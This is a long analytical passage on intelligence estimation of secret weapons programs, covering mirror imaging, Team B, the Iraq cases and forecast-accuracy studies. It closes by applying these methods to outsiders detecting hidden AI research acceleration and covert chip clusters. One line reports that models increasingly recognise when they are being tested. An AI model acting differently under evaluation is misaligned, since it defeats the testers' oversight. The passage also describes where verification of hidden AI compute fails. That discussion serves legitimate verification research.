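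That map could have settled the dispute in 1979, but only the Soviets had the addresses. Settling it would still have revealed only that one laboratory held anthrax and had let some escape. Western governments learned the program's scale from people who had worked in it, beginning with Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Leningrad institute, who defected to Britain in 1989 and described a network of ostensibly civilian laboratories.

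## Correcting for mirror imaging and worst-case incentives

Before Vladimir Pasechnik defected, Western governments had little evidence about Soviet biological weapons. Outsiders in that position fill the gaps with assumptions. Two habits often distort these assumptions. One is mirror imaging, which led American scientists in 1942 to judge German progress by their own. The other is treating a worst-case estimate, the most a rival could do, as a description of what the rival is doing.

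Mirror imaging can make an estimate too high or too low, while worst-case thinking can only raise it. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999), a book of articles written for CIA analysts, describes mirror imaging as filling gaps in one's knowledge by assuming that the other side would do what the United States would do in the same circumstances. The estimate is too high if the rival is less able or less determined than the analyst's own country, as with the German bomb. It is too low if the rival wants something that the analyst's country would not want in its place, as India did in 1998.

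In October 1964 American intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union would have 400 to 700 ICBM launchers in mid-1970. It had 1,371, so the middle of the forecast range was only 40 percent of the actual number. Even the Air Force, which usually gave the highest figures, expected only 600 to 900. Garthoff explains in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* that the estimators thought the Soviets wanted enough missiles to deter an attack, and that a few hundred would be enough.

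Garthoff finds this hard to understand, because the United States also wanted mainly to deter an attack and had already chosen to build more than 1,000 ICBMs. The estimators would have been much closer if they had assumed that the Soviets would do what the Americans were doing. Instead, they assumed that the Soviets held the American theory of how many missiles a country needs, which the Americans themselves did not follow.

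### The cost of a miss and the cost of a false alarm

An analyst who misses a threat usually suffers more than one who raises a false alarm. Let a missed program cost 20 units of harm and a false alarm 1 unit, and let the analyst think there is a 10% chance that the program exists. Saying nothing has an expected cost of 0.1 × 20 = 2. Raising the alarm has an expected cost of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The analyst should raise the alarm even though the program probably does not exist. In general, it pays to warn when the probability is above

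cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss),

which here is 1 ÷ 21, or about 5%.

As in the search for a German bomb, the need for precautions is no reason to change the 10% estimate. If an analyst writes "likely" because readers ignore a warning of 10%, a cautious reader will add a safety margin to an estimate that already includes one.

Analysts also have more reason than their country does to prefer a false alarm to a missed threat. A committee looks for whoever failed to predict a surprise attack, but an analyst who raised a false alarm can say that the country's precautions deterred the rival or that the program is still hidden. Garthoff objects that analysts treated Soviet plans as fixed, when the Soviets might build more in response to what the Americans built. An overestimate that led the Americans to build more could then help create the threat it described.

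Budgets and elections can add to the pressure to overestimate a threat, as they did during the missile gap. But officials who want an arms treaty have reason to prefer a low estimate.

### Team B

The low forecasts of the 1960s made some officials suspicious of all later ones. In August 1975 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, proposed to President Ford that outsiders examine the same secret data and write a competing analysis. William Colby, the CIA's director, put the board off. His successor, George Bush, agreed in 1976. The Los Angeles Times (1993) attributes the change to that year's election, in which Ford faced a strong challenge from the right of his party.

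Two of the three outside panels examined technical questions about Soviet air defences and the accuracy of Soviet missiles. The third, under the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, examined Soviet objectives and is the one people usually mean by Team B. Its members had twelve weeks or less. They wrote in their report, CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), that the organisers had deliberately chosen people known to take a "more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the agencies did.

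Team B's main criticism of the National Intelligence Estimates was mirror imaging. American satellites and listening posts supplied good data on Soviet weapons but little on what Soviet leaders wanted. According to Team B, the estimators filled that gap with American ideas, above all that nuclear war would be mutual suicide and that nuclear weapons were useful only to deter it. Team B concluded that Soviet leaders wanted military superiority and thought they could fight and win a nuclear war. It also concluded that the Soviet threat might peak in about 1980 to 1983.

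The criticism of the 1960s forecasts was fair. But knowing that Soviet leaders did not think like Americans does not tell us how they did think, and Team B assumed the most dangerous possibility. For example, the Soviets had spent heavily on ways of finding American missile submarines without using sound. Team B had no evidence that the Soviets had deployed such a system, found this "difficult to understand", and suggested that they might already have done so. Because Team B reasoned this way even without evidence of deployment, a lack of evidence could never count against the threat.

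Team B did some mirror imaging of its own. It argued that the Backfire, a Soviet medium bomber, might be meant for attacks on the United States because it could refuel in flight. It pointed out that the Americans planned to refuel their own shorter-range FB-111 for attacks on the Soviet Union. Team B acknowledged that the Soviets had too few tanker aircraft for this and had done little refuelling practice.

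The table compares some of Team B's claims with what happened. Most of the outcomes come from Garthoff.

| Team B's claim in 1976 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| The Soviets would probably build a substantial number of Backfires, perhaps 500 by early 1984 | 235 |
| They could add a stage to their mobile SS-20 missiles to reach the United States, and would keep that option | They converted none |
| The related SS-16, a mobile ICBM, would continue "apace" | They deployed none |
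| Competition from the civilian economy would not restrain their strategic forces | Soviet leaders had just cut back the rate of military spending and did not raise it for nine years |
| Within ten years they might expect enough superiority to challenge the West directly | Ten years later Mikhail Gorbachev was proposing radical disarmament |

Garthoff concludes that virtually all of Team B's criticisms of the estimate proved wrong. He took part in the arms talks that Team B's members distrusted, so he is not a neutral judge, but others support much of his conclusion. In *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, Podvig (2008) used Soviet archival documents to show that American estimates substantially overstated the accuracy of Soviet missiles and the strength of their silos. He found that the Soviets could not have launched a successful first strike and probably never tried to gain that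 ability.

In interviews published by the National Security Archive, former Soviet officials said that by the late 1960s their leaders accepted nuclear forces as a deterrent. This evidence is weaker than the missile data, because retired officials have reason to describe their country's plans as defensive. The same interviews show that the Soviet side also assumed the worst. Satellites had shown that American missile silos were poorly protected and close together, so the Soviet high command concluded that the Americans meant to fire those missiles first.

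The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) still credits Team B with exposing faults that persist in American assessments. Senator Malcolm Wallop argued in 1978 that the estimates had been out of touch with Soviet programs for ten years in a row. They had been too low for most of the 1960s, but the agencies had stopped making that mistake before Team B met. In 1970, when the Soviets had 1,371 ICBM launchers, the agencies gave a very wide range of possible future forces, from 1,350 to 2,100, and the later figure of about 1,600 fell within it.

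### Iraq before 1991

In the 1980s Iraq secretly enriched uranium, partly with a method the Americans had used for the Hiroshima bomb. Machines called calutrons give uranium atoms an electric charge and send them through a magnetic field. The lighter uranium-235 atoms curve more tightly than the others, so workers can collect them separately. The method uses a lot of electricity and labour, and the Americans replaced it with gaseous diffusion after the Second World War.

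Western analysts considered calutrons obsolete and gave little thought to whether Iraq might build them. But the method had advantages for Iraq, since much of the design was public and Iraqi factories could make many of the parts without buying equipment that foreign governments were watching. The analysts had judged the method by what suited the United States, which had better options.

During the Gulf War of 1991, coalition air planners did not know that Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, was Iraq's main enrichment site. A defector described Iraq's calutrons after the war. That June, international inspectors photographed some of the equipment on trucks leaving a military site while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. The program was far larger than Western agencies had thought.

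### Iraq in 2002

Inspectors dismantled Iraq's nuclear program during the 1990s and left the country in December 1998, after which American agencies had few sources there. In October 2002, before Congress voted on whether to authorise war, the agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate written in about three weeks. They judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. The State Department's intelligence bureau did not accept the nuclear judgement. After the invasion, investigators found no chemical or biological stockpiles and no revived nuclear program.

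The main evidence for the nuclear judgement was Iraq's attempt to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes. CIA analysts thought the tubes were for centrifuges, partly because they seemed too strong and too finely made for ordinary rockets. Energy Department experts, who knew more about centrifuges, correctly thought the tubes suited rockets Iraq already made. The CIA's argument rested partly on what a sensible buyer would pay for a rocket part, but Iraq had bought similar tubes for rockets before.

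The evidence on other weapons was no better. Satellite photographs appeared to show more activity at suspected chemical sites, but the satellites had also begun photographing those sites more often. An Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, described mobile laboratories for making germ weapons. American analysts relied on German reports of his account, which he later admitted he had made up.

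Saddam Hussein's behaviour seemed to confirm all this. He had obstructed inspectors for years, even though this kept Iraq under economic sanctions, and analysts reasoned that a leader with nothing to hide would have let them in. But Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological stocks in 1991, partly in secret and without records good enough to prove it. Saddam was also concerned about how he appeared to Iran, which he had fought from 1980 to 1988. After his capture he told an FBI interviewer that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about how the United States would react to his keeping inspectors out.

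It is unclear how far Saddam Hussein meant to deceive anyone. In December 2002 Iraq truthfully told the United Nations that it had no weapons of mass destruction, which a leader trying to frighten Iran would have had reason to avoid. Saddam explained his motives as a prisoner who had lost a war, and he may have presented confusion as strategy. Whatever he intended, analysts who assumed that he cared mainly about American threats overlooked a plausible reason for his secrecy, which was to deter Iran.

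### What the inquiries found

Three official inquiries reported on the Iraq intelligence in 2004 and 2005. The US Senate's intelligence committee criticised analysts for building one uncertain judgement on another without carrying the uncertainty forward. A British committee under Lord Butler found that analysts had overreacted to earlier underestimates, so worst-case estimates lost their qualifications and became the accepted view. An American presidential commission concluded that almost all the agencies' judgements about Iraq's weapons had been wrong. In *Issues for the US Intelligence Community*, a review by former senior intelligence officers, Kerr, Wolfe and colleagues (2005) mainly blamed uncritical acceptance of established positions.

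In *Reports, politics, and intelligence failures* (2006), the political scientist Robert Jervis reviewed the three official inquiries. He argued that better analysis would have made the agencies less certain but would not have led them to the opposite conclusion, because their inference was more plausible at the time than the truth.

A short calculation supports him. Before 1991, analysts might have thought they had an 80% chance of detecting an Iraqi nuclear program. If they had started with a 50% probability that one existed and then found nothing, that probability would have fallen to about 17%. The discovery of the calutrons should have greatly lowered their estimate of the chance of detection, perhaps to 30%. Finding nothing would then have reduced the probability of a program only to about 41%. Missing the program before 1991 was a good reason to say "we do not know" in 2002, but it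 was not evidence that Iraq had restarted the program.

The Senate committee and the presidential commission found no analysts who had changed their judgements because of political pressure, but Rovner (2012) argues that pressure led the agencies to transform their worst-case scenarios before the war. Jervis puts less weight on pressure. French and German intelligence also suspected hidden weapons although their governments opposed the war, so pressure cannot explain the basic belief. It could still explain why the American agencies expressed that belief so confidently.

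### How well the remedies work

Heuer's best-known remedy is the analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst lists every plausible explanation, compares each item of evidence with all of them, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. In the Iraqi case, Saddam's obstruction of inspectors was about as likely if he was hiding weapons as if he was hiding weakness from Iran, so it did little to favour either explanation. The method helps only if somebody has listed the second explanation, which an analyst prone to mirror imaging is likely to overlook.

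The experimental evidence for the method is mixed. In a study published in 2019, Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use it or not on the same problem. Those who used it did not follow all the steps. The method did not clearly reduce the tendency to favour a first guess, and it may have made the analysts' judgements less consistent.

An analyst can also ask early on what evidence would prove a belief wrong. Hudson Institute's *The Slippery Nature of Secrets*, a review of a book by Jervis, describes a reasoning error that CIA analysts made before the 1979 Iranian revolution. They assumed that the Shah would crack down if he were in serious danger, so they took his restraint as a sign that he was safe, and events could not contradict them until it was too late.

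The 1976 experiment provides some evidence in favour of outside review. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found in *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978) that the two technical panels debated usefully with the agencies' analysts and made a constructive contribution. It found that the panel on objectives produced less give-and-take because its organisers had chosen members with only one point of view. The committee recommended more outside reviews by broadly representative groups.

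Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan disagreed about the membership. He argued that because the agencies had been underestimating, it made sense to appoint people who doubted them, just as sceptics of the missile gap would have made a useful panel in 1962. This is reasonable, but a government has to know which way its analysts are wrong before it can choose the right critics, and by 1976 the direction of the error was changing. Wallop objected that the committee had assessed the quality of the two sides' work without asking which side was right. Its findings are therefore evidence that some panels argued better, not that they were more accurate.

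Stating probabilities as numbers removes one source of exaggeration. Sherman Kent of the CIA's Board of National Estimates found that colleagues who had agreed to call a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility" had meant anything from a 20% to an 80% chance. Using numbers would have exposed the disagreement. Numerical estimates also let others check a forecaster's record over many cases, though they do not make any single forecast better.

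Estimators can also state separately what a rival could do and what it will probably do. Senator Gary Hart, who thought Team B had been a political effort to produce a bleaker estimate, wanted the CIA's director to give both. The agencies had partly done this for Iraq. Duck of Minerva's *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis* (2012) recounts former CIA analyst Paul Pillar's argument that they thought Saddam was unlikely to use weapons of mass destruction against the United States, or to give them to terrorists, unless the Americans invaded. That judgment did not stop the war. In 1957, readers had treated 500 possible Soviet missiles as a forecast despite a similar distinction. Stating the two separately takes little effort, but it helps only if people read the qualification.

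### When planning for the worst makes sense

Planning for the worst is rational when missing a secret program would be ruinous and precautions are cheap. In 1947 Lewis Strauss pushed for air sampling to detect Soviet nuclear tests, although the first test seemed years away. The resulting network detected that test, cost little, and threatened nobody. The Manhattan Project was far more expensive, but in 1942 American leaders could reasonably fear that losing a race for the bomb would mean losing the war.

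The argument is weaker when the precaution itself can cause a disaster. If invading a country would do as much harm as failing to stop its program, the rule for false alarms and misses raises the threshold from about 5% in the earlier example to 50%. The agencies' own view implied that invading Iraq was riskier still, because they thought an invasion was the event most likely to make Saddam use the weapons they believed he had. A planner who considered only the worst Saddam might do if left alone would have missed this danger.

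Analysts can leave the choice of response to the people responsible for it. If analysts estimate a 10% chance of a weapon and describe the harm it would do, a president has enough reason to pay for air sampling but little reason to start a war, whereas calling the weapon "likely" makes both look justified.

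## Checking how often outside estimates were right

The failed estimates of Iraq's weapons led to three official inquiries, but governments rarely investigate an estimate that turns out to be right. Public investigations "expose assessment failures rather than the baseline of competence", as the researcher Alexander Bollfrass wrote on the political science website Good Authority. To find out how often estimates are right, someone has to collect all the estimates of one kind and compare each with what happened. Most intelligence organisations do not track their own forecasts this way (Mandel and Irwin, 2021, *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*), so academics have done much of the work.

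### Two hundred judgements about nuclear intentions

For *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, the political scientist Nicholas Miller collected the judgements in American National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs) from 1957 to 1966 about whether other countries were seeking nuclear weapons or would do so. He called a judgement testable if its wording implied that the odds were better or worse than even. He excluded about a fifth of the judgements because they relied on words such as "could", "might" or "possibly", which left 199. If a judgement gave no period, he allowed ten years, the period the NIEs were supposed to cover. He counted a judgement as correct if the analysts thought something more likely than not and it happened, or less likely than not and it did not happen.

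The analysts were right 156 times out of 199, or 78%. The *Online Appendix for "Learning to Predict Proliferation"* shows that they were right in 21 cases out of 43 in 1957 and 1958, and in 135 out of 156, or 87%, from 1960 to 1966. Most of the early mistakes were false alarms. In the 1950s the analysts wrongly attributed nuclear ambitions at least twice to each of seven countries, including Canada, Japan and Sweden, but they were much more accurate about the same countries in the 1960s.

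These percentages need a baseline, because most countries never try to build nuclear weapons and an analyst can do fairly well by always answering "no". By the appendix's counts, that answer would have been right 125 times out of 199, or 63%. In 1957 and 1958 it would have scored 58%, better than the analysts' 49%. From 1960 on it would have scored 64%, so the analysts' 87% took some skill. The NIEs concentrated on countries that might want a bomb. If they had covered every country, always answering "no" would have scored much higher.

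Miller concludes that the analysts learned from their early failures. He rules out better satellites as the main reason because estimates about allies improved, while the satellites mostly photographed other countries. The analysts did not become vaguer either. His argument by elimination is reasonable, but the early estimates cover two years and repeat similar mistakes about the same countries. The 43 judgements therefore amount to far fewer than 43 independent tests, and dropping one bad assumption could explain much of the improvement.

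The ten-year period also hides errors of timing. An analyst who said in 1948 that the Soviet Union would have a bomb within ten years would have been right, while the date the CIA actually gave was four years too late. After Miller allowed for other differences, judgements that gave a more specific period than ten years were about 34 percentage points less likely to be correct.

### Why another count gives more than 90%

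Bollfrass compared American, British and German assessments of nuclear programs during the Cold War. In his article for Good Authority, he calculates that British and American assessments were correct well over 90% of the time, while those by continental European agencies were wrong half the time. He does not explain his scoring there, so any explanation of the gap between his figure and Miller's 78% is partly guesswork.

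One likely reason is that Miller scored only intentions, while Bollfrass also considered what countries were able to build. *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, Bollfrass's later study of India and Argentina, found that analysts usually described current capabilities accurately but had much more trouble with intentions. More than a fifth of Miller's judgements also come from 1957 and 1958, when accuracy was poor. Miller and Bollfrass may have treated vague wording differently too. Bollfrass describes one American estimate of India from 1966 as "vague but accurate", while Miller would have excluded any judgement too vague to score. Much the same analysts could therefore have a 90% record in one study and an 80% record in the other.

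The study of India and Argentina covers assessments from the 1960s to the 1980s. Bollfrass found that a minority were clear overestimates, some of which came from expecting an arms race. In 1965, for example, British analysts worried about India's reaction to China's bomb and overstated how quickly India could test one. He found no such pattern for Argentina, whose rivalry with Brazil was more about prestige than security. The contrast is suggestive, but two countries are too few to separate the effect of a rival from other differences between them.

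Extra information helped analysts with reactors and factories but not reliably with intentions. American, British and West German analysts assumed that India would not make explosives with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied, but India did so in 1974. An American review later found that analysts had paid little attention to the few reports that pointed to India's intentions. Assumptions also affected estimates of Soviet missiles. In the late 1950s, British analysts had almost the same raw intelligence as the Americans, but their different assumptions made them more accurate about intercontinental missiles and relatively inaccurate about shorter-range ones.

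### Studies that found mostly overestimates

Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount are more critical in their 2014 study of American nuclear estimates. An early version, *Misunderestimation* (2006), examined 16 of the 25 states thought to have tried to develop nuclear weapons. It concluded that the United States had overestimated their programs much more often than it had underestimated them or got them right, mainly because of existing policy. Koch reports nine overestimates out of 16 in *Weapons grade*, a magazine article about Montgomery's research.

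This result differs from Miller's partly because the sample leaves out countries that never tried to get a bomb, where "no" was the right answer. The study also gives each country one verdict, so a long series of accurate reports can count as a single failure. The result is harder to reconcile with Bollfrass's claim that underestimates have been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s, because both claims are about the progress of nuclear programs. The two scholars evidently disagree about what counts as an error. Analysts can also exaggerate how many countries will seek a bomb and still underrate a country determined to get one, and the American record contains both mistakes.

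Some of the overprediction comes from treating a country's ability to build a bomb as a sign that it would build one. But a forecast can also look like an overestimate because people acted on it. Ominous American predictions informed policies that strengthened the international rules against the spread of nuclear weapons. If those policies persuaded some countries not to build a bomb, the predictions were better than they look, though nobody can measure by how much.

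The verdict on a case can also change after someone has scored it. In 2010 Montgomery doubted the American claim that North Korea had a serious uranium enrichment program. That November North Korea showed visiting American scientists a hall full of centrifuges. The earlier estimates may still have exaggerated the program's size or speed, but a scholar would now be less likely to call them a false alarm. Historians still dispute whether Argentina wanted a bomb. Even for the older American estimates, Miller's result falls from 78% to 75% with a different scholar's list of countries that pursued nuclear weapons.

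### Whether analysts know how sure to be

An analyst can be right most of the time and still be too confident, so it matters whether the stated probabilities match the results. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts that a Canadian intelligence unit made between 2005 and 2011. The analysts had given each forecast a probability from 0/10 to 10/10, and experts on each subject checked what happened.

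Mandel and Barnes used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 0.9 for something that happens scores (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, and an analyst who always said 50% would score 0.25. The Canadian analysts scored 0.074, and 94% of their forecasts were on the correct side of 50%. Always giving the more common answer would have been right only about 60% of the time. If anything, the analysts were too cautious. Mandel and Barnes had to treat a forecast of 75% as 90% to match the results.

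The American nuclear estimates of 1957 and 1958 had a Brier score of 0.381 on the alternative list of nuclear programs, which is worse than the 0.25 the analysts would have scored by saying 50% every time. They treated 14 events as certain, but only six happened.

The Canadian result does not carry over to long forecasts about secret programs. Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, point out that 96% of the Canadian forecasts looked less than a year ahead. They also doubt the difficulty ratings, because experts rated the questions after the answers were known. Once a year has passed without a clash between China and Japan, for example, a forecast of peace looks easy, even if the two countries nearly fought. The Brier score also penalizes a missed danger no more than a false alarm, so an analyst whose only error was failing to predict a world war would have an excellent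 score.

In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), Mandel and Barnes tested whether the analysts' good results came from easy questions. They found no sign of this, since the key judgements in each report were as accurate as the rest. But they could score only 2,013 of the 3,622 forecasts, because the other 44% were worded too imprecisely to turn into probabilities. That makes it harder to know what the analysts had told their readers.

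Other officials may be less cautious than the Canadians. Friedman tested about 2,000 national security officials and found them overconfident. The Canadians knew that readers would hold them to their forecasts, which may have made them more careful.

Analysts can also overcorrect. Tetlock and Mellers warn that an agency blamed for a mistake may simply try to avoid repeating it, which trades misses for false alarms without improving its judgement. Estimates of the Soviet bomb programme may be an example. The CIA had expected the first test several years later than it happened. Garthoff quotes a 1950 estimate that the Soviets had 25 available bombs, when they had no stockpile of weapons ready for use.

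### Programs missing from the statistics

If a secret program is never discovered, an estimate that it didn't exist is counted as correct. Suppose 10 out of 100 countries have secret programs, and an agency finds five of them without raising a false alarm. It is right about 95% of the countries but has found only half of the programs. If three of the programs it missed never come to light, scholars will conclude that it was right about 98% of the countries and found five out of seven programs, or 71%.

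Missing a secret program, or discovering it late, may barely lower the accuracy score even after the program comes to light. An American committee reviewed in 1961 why the agencies had been slow to discover Israel's nuclear program, yet nine of Miller's 11 testable judgements about Israel count as correct. In 1978 Argentina began building a secret uranium enrichment plant, fully known to only about a dozen people in the country. The American, British and West German assessments did not mention it before Argentina announced it in 1983. Bollfrass nevertheless rates the British assessments of 1979 and 1980 as accurate about Argentina's intentions. That rating is probably right, because Argentina was probably not seeking a bomb. But if it had been, the analysts would have had the same evidence and been badly wrong.

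### The cases compared

The table lists estimates from the cases discussed so far. We cannot calculate a success rate from them, because historians tend to study surprises. The error factor (estimate divided by true value) uses the midpoint of any range.

The most accurate estimates were of German tanks, the height of the Soviet Moon rocket and the power supply of a Soviet enrichment plant. In each case, analysts measured something that already existed, using evidence closely tied to it. The largest error, a factor of 42, came from forecasting how many missiles Soviet leaders would want. Analysts also made some bad estimates from serial numbers and satellite photographs when they misunderstood what they were counting or overlooked part of the program.

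| Question and date of estimate | Method | Estimate | Truth | Error factor or direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was there an American bomb program? (1942) | Missing fission papers | Yes | Yes | Correct |
| When could Germany have a bomb? (American, 1942) | American pace plus a German head start | 1943 | Never built one | Far too early |
| Was the German bomb project making real progress? (British, 1943) | Agents, intercepts, physicists' whereabouts | No | No | Correct |
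| German tanks made in August 1942 | Joint estimate by intelligence agencies | 1,550 | 342 | 4.5 |
| German tanks made in August 1942 | Serial numbers | 327 | 342 | 0.96 |
| V-1 bombs made in June and July 1944 | Markings on components | 18,000 | 6,000 or fewer | At least 3 |
| V-2 rockets made by mid-September 1944 | Serial numbers on wreckage | At least 670 | About 1,900 | 0.35 |
| First Soviet nuclear test (1948) | Supply of uranium ore | Mid-1953 | August 1949 | Wait 4.5 times too long |
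| Power supply of a Soviet enrichment plant (1959) | Photograph of a control room, published sources | 1,000 megawatts | About 910, from a later outside estimate | 1.1 |
| Soviet ICBM launchers in mid-1961 (February 1960) | Assumed Soviet needs | 140–200 | 4 | 42 |
| Soviet ICBM launchers in September 1961 (that month) | Satellite photographs and missile tests | 10–25 | 4 | 4 |
| First Chinese nuclear test (August 1964) | Photographs of the test site and a reactor | Mid-1965 at the earliest | October 1964 | Wait 6 times too long |
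| Soviet ICBM launchers in mid-1970 (October 1964) | Assumed Soviet goals | 400–700 | 1,371 | 0.40 |
| Height of the Soviet Moon rocket (1967) | Satellite photographs | 335 feet | About 345 feet | 0.97 |
| First Soviet crewed Moon landing (1967) | Progress of the launch site, expected flight tests | 1970–71 | Never happened | Too early |
| Soviet Backfire bombers by early 1984 (Team B, 1976) | Assumed Soviet goals | Perhaps 500 | 235 | 2.1 |
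| Soviet plutonium by the end of 1983 | Krypton-85 in the air | At most about 140 tonnes | Between 100 and 200 tonnes, from a later outside estimate | Consistent |
| Did Iraq have a large nuclear program? (before 1991) | Assumed Iraq would not use an obsolete method | No | Yes | Missed |
| Was Aum Shinrikyo making nerve gas? (before 1995) | Police and customs reports that nobody combined | No estimate | Yes | Missed |
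| Would India test soon? (1998) | Satellite photographs, assumptions about the new government | No sign of it | Tested on 11 May | Missed |
| Was Iraq rebuilding its nuclear program? (2002) | Aluminium tubes and Iraqi secrecy | Yes | No | False alarm |

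## Which methods carry over to hidden AI research acceleration

AI research acceleration, the speed-up that a developer's research gets from its own AI systems, is a rate, whereas outsiders' most accurate historical estimates were of tanks and rockets. Most of the historical methods detect or measure something physical, so they are better suited to finding a secret project than to estimating acceleration at a well-known company that sells its models but doesn't disclose the pace of its research.

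### Accounting for the chips

Advanced AI chips are the closest equivalent to uranium ore, and a few companies control the supply. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced chips, only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them, and three firms make the special memory they need. Analysts can therefore estimate total production and trace sales without collecting serial numbers.

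*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses a material balance to work out how large a hidden cluster of chips could be. Its figures come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing.

1. The world has about 20.2 million frontier AI chips.
2. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them, which leaves 4.5 million.
3. It attributes about 1.1 million of those to China. The other 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners.
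4. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that analysts could trace much of the 4.5 million too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

The largest hidden cluster could therefore contain about a million chips. The last step in reaching that figure is a judgement, and small errors can change the result a lot, as they did when the CIA subtracted ordinary customers' electricity from the Urals total. If factories had made 2% more chips than Epoch AI estimates, another 400,000 would be unaccounted for and the limit would rise by 40%. Knowing who owns the chips also doesn't establish where they are. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centers accounts for only about 15% of them.

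The limit is probably generous. If each chip needed about a kilowatt, a million would draw 1,000 megawatts, as much as Charles Reeves estimated for the whole Soviet enrichment plant. Anyone hiding that many would probably have to split them among many sites.

The balance puts an upper limit on the computing a secret project could have, but it is almost no help in estimating how fast a known company's research is going. That company's chips are already among the 15.7 million, and it can speed up its research without buying more, by running a better model on the same chips or by moving chips from customers to research. If a company with a million chips raised the share running its AI researchers from 5% to 20%, its AI research labour would quadruple, but the chip accounts would not change. Even someone who knew the new share could not work out the research speed, because the AI researchers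 might be waiting for experiments to finish or for people to make decisions.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing used to train the models, did not explain the change. An outsider who judged Anthropic's progress by its training compute would have missed the speedup.

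### What satellites can see

Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites can reliably find data centers above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. A data center of that size needs cooling equipment that looks unusually large for its building. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling units look like those on hospitals and supermarkets. At 100, everything fits in a 12-metre shipping container.

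The evidence for the 10-megawatt threshold is thin. It comes from one researcher's image classifier, which found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the operators of those data centers were not trying to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out a concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

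Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, examined whether a large AI cluster could be hidden on the seabed. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would need 150 to 200 megawatts, which existing undersea cables could deliver. Repairs would be the main difficulty. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, training stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, and technicians cannot easily reach a sealed capsule underwater. Satellites would probably not detect the heat of the working cluster, but they could see the shipyards and cable-laying vessels during construction. Teague and colleagues consider underground sites or disguised buildings on land more likely.

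Judging a program's purpose from its hardware is even harder for AI than it was for the Soviet Moon program. The Soviet launch site could serve a Moon landing or a space station, and changing the plan took a government decision. A company can switch the same chips from answering customers' questions to running AI systems that do research within minutes, and both jobs look the same from orbit. Inspectors could learn more by measuring each chip's power draw and memory use, but they would need the owner's cooperation.

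### Silence, releases and tests

Georgy Flerov noticed that Western physicists had stopped publishing on fission. The AI counterpart would be a developer that stopped publishing its methods. This would be weak evidence of acceleration, with a likelihood ratio probably not far above 1, because companies have commercial reasons to keep methods secret however fast their research is moving.

Rudolf Peierls checked whether German physicists were still teaching. His method carries over better, at least for finding a secret government project. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, by Aaron Scher, estimates that plausibly thousands or tens of thousands of people matter to frontier AI. One of Scher's proposals is to interview such people, and analysts could also notice if many of them left their jobs without explanation. The check would not help analysts judge a company's research speed,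 because its researchers would still be in their usual jobs.

Delayed model releases hide more from outsiders than missing papers do. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. Anthropic had publicly estimated that its progress had sped up by a factor of 1.7. METR's estimate was 1.9, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes the difference to the unreleased models that METR included. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone looking only at public models could still have claimed that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump. Analysts who counted V-2 rockets from wreckage had a similar problem with the rockets that Germany never fired at England.

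The difference between 1.7 and 1.9 is small compared with METR's range of 1.5 to 2.8, so the published figure was a fair guide. But the company chose when to publish it, and outsiders could not have calculated it themselves until the models were released.

Testing a released model is the closest equivalent of collecting fallout from a nuclear explosion. If a model were much better than its developer's computing and staff would predict, that would suggest something had sped up the research. Scher includes such tests in his list of 28 ways to check whether developers are obeying a ban on AI research. He notes that researchers cannot yet predict a model's abilities well from what went into it, and that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. A surprising score is therefore only a reason to investigate further. Testing at release also comes late. Apollo Research's *Embedded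 Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most serious risks arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before its release.

### Human sources

Human sources probably carry over best. Scher thinks that whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence gathering would be the most effective ways to detect covert AI projects. He suggests protecting and paying whistleblowers, as the US securities regulator does. The regulator has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010.

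Fewer than one in a thousand of the Manhattan Project's employees spied for the Soviets, so a program can lose its main secrets even when most of its staff are loyal. The spies usually acted out of communist conviction, whereas an AI researcher might act out of loyalty to a country, belief in open software, fear of what the technology could do, or a wish for money. Money may matter more than it did in the 1940s, because an AI company's employee risks being fired or sued, while an atomic spy risked execution.

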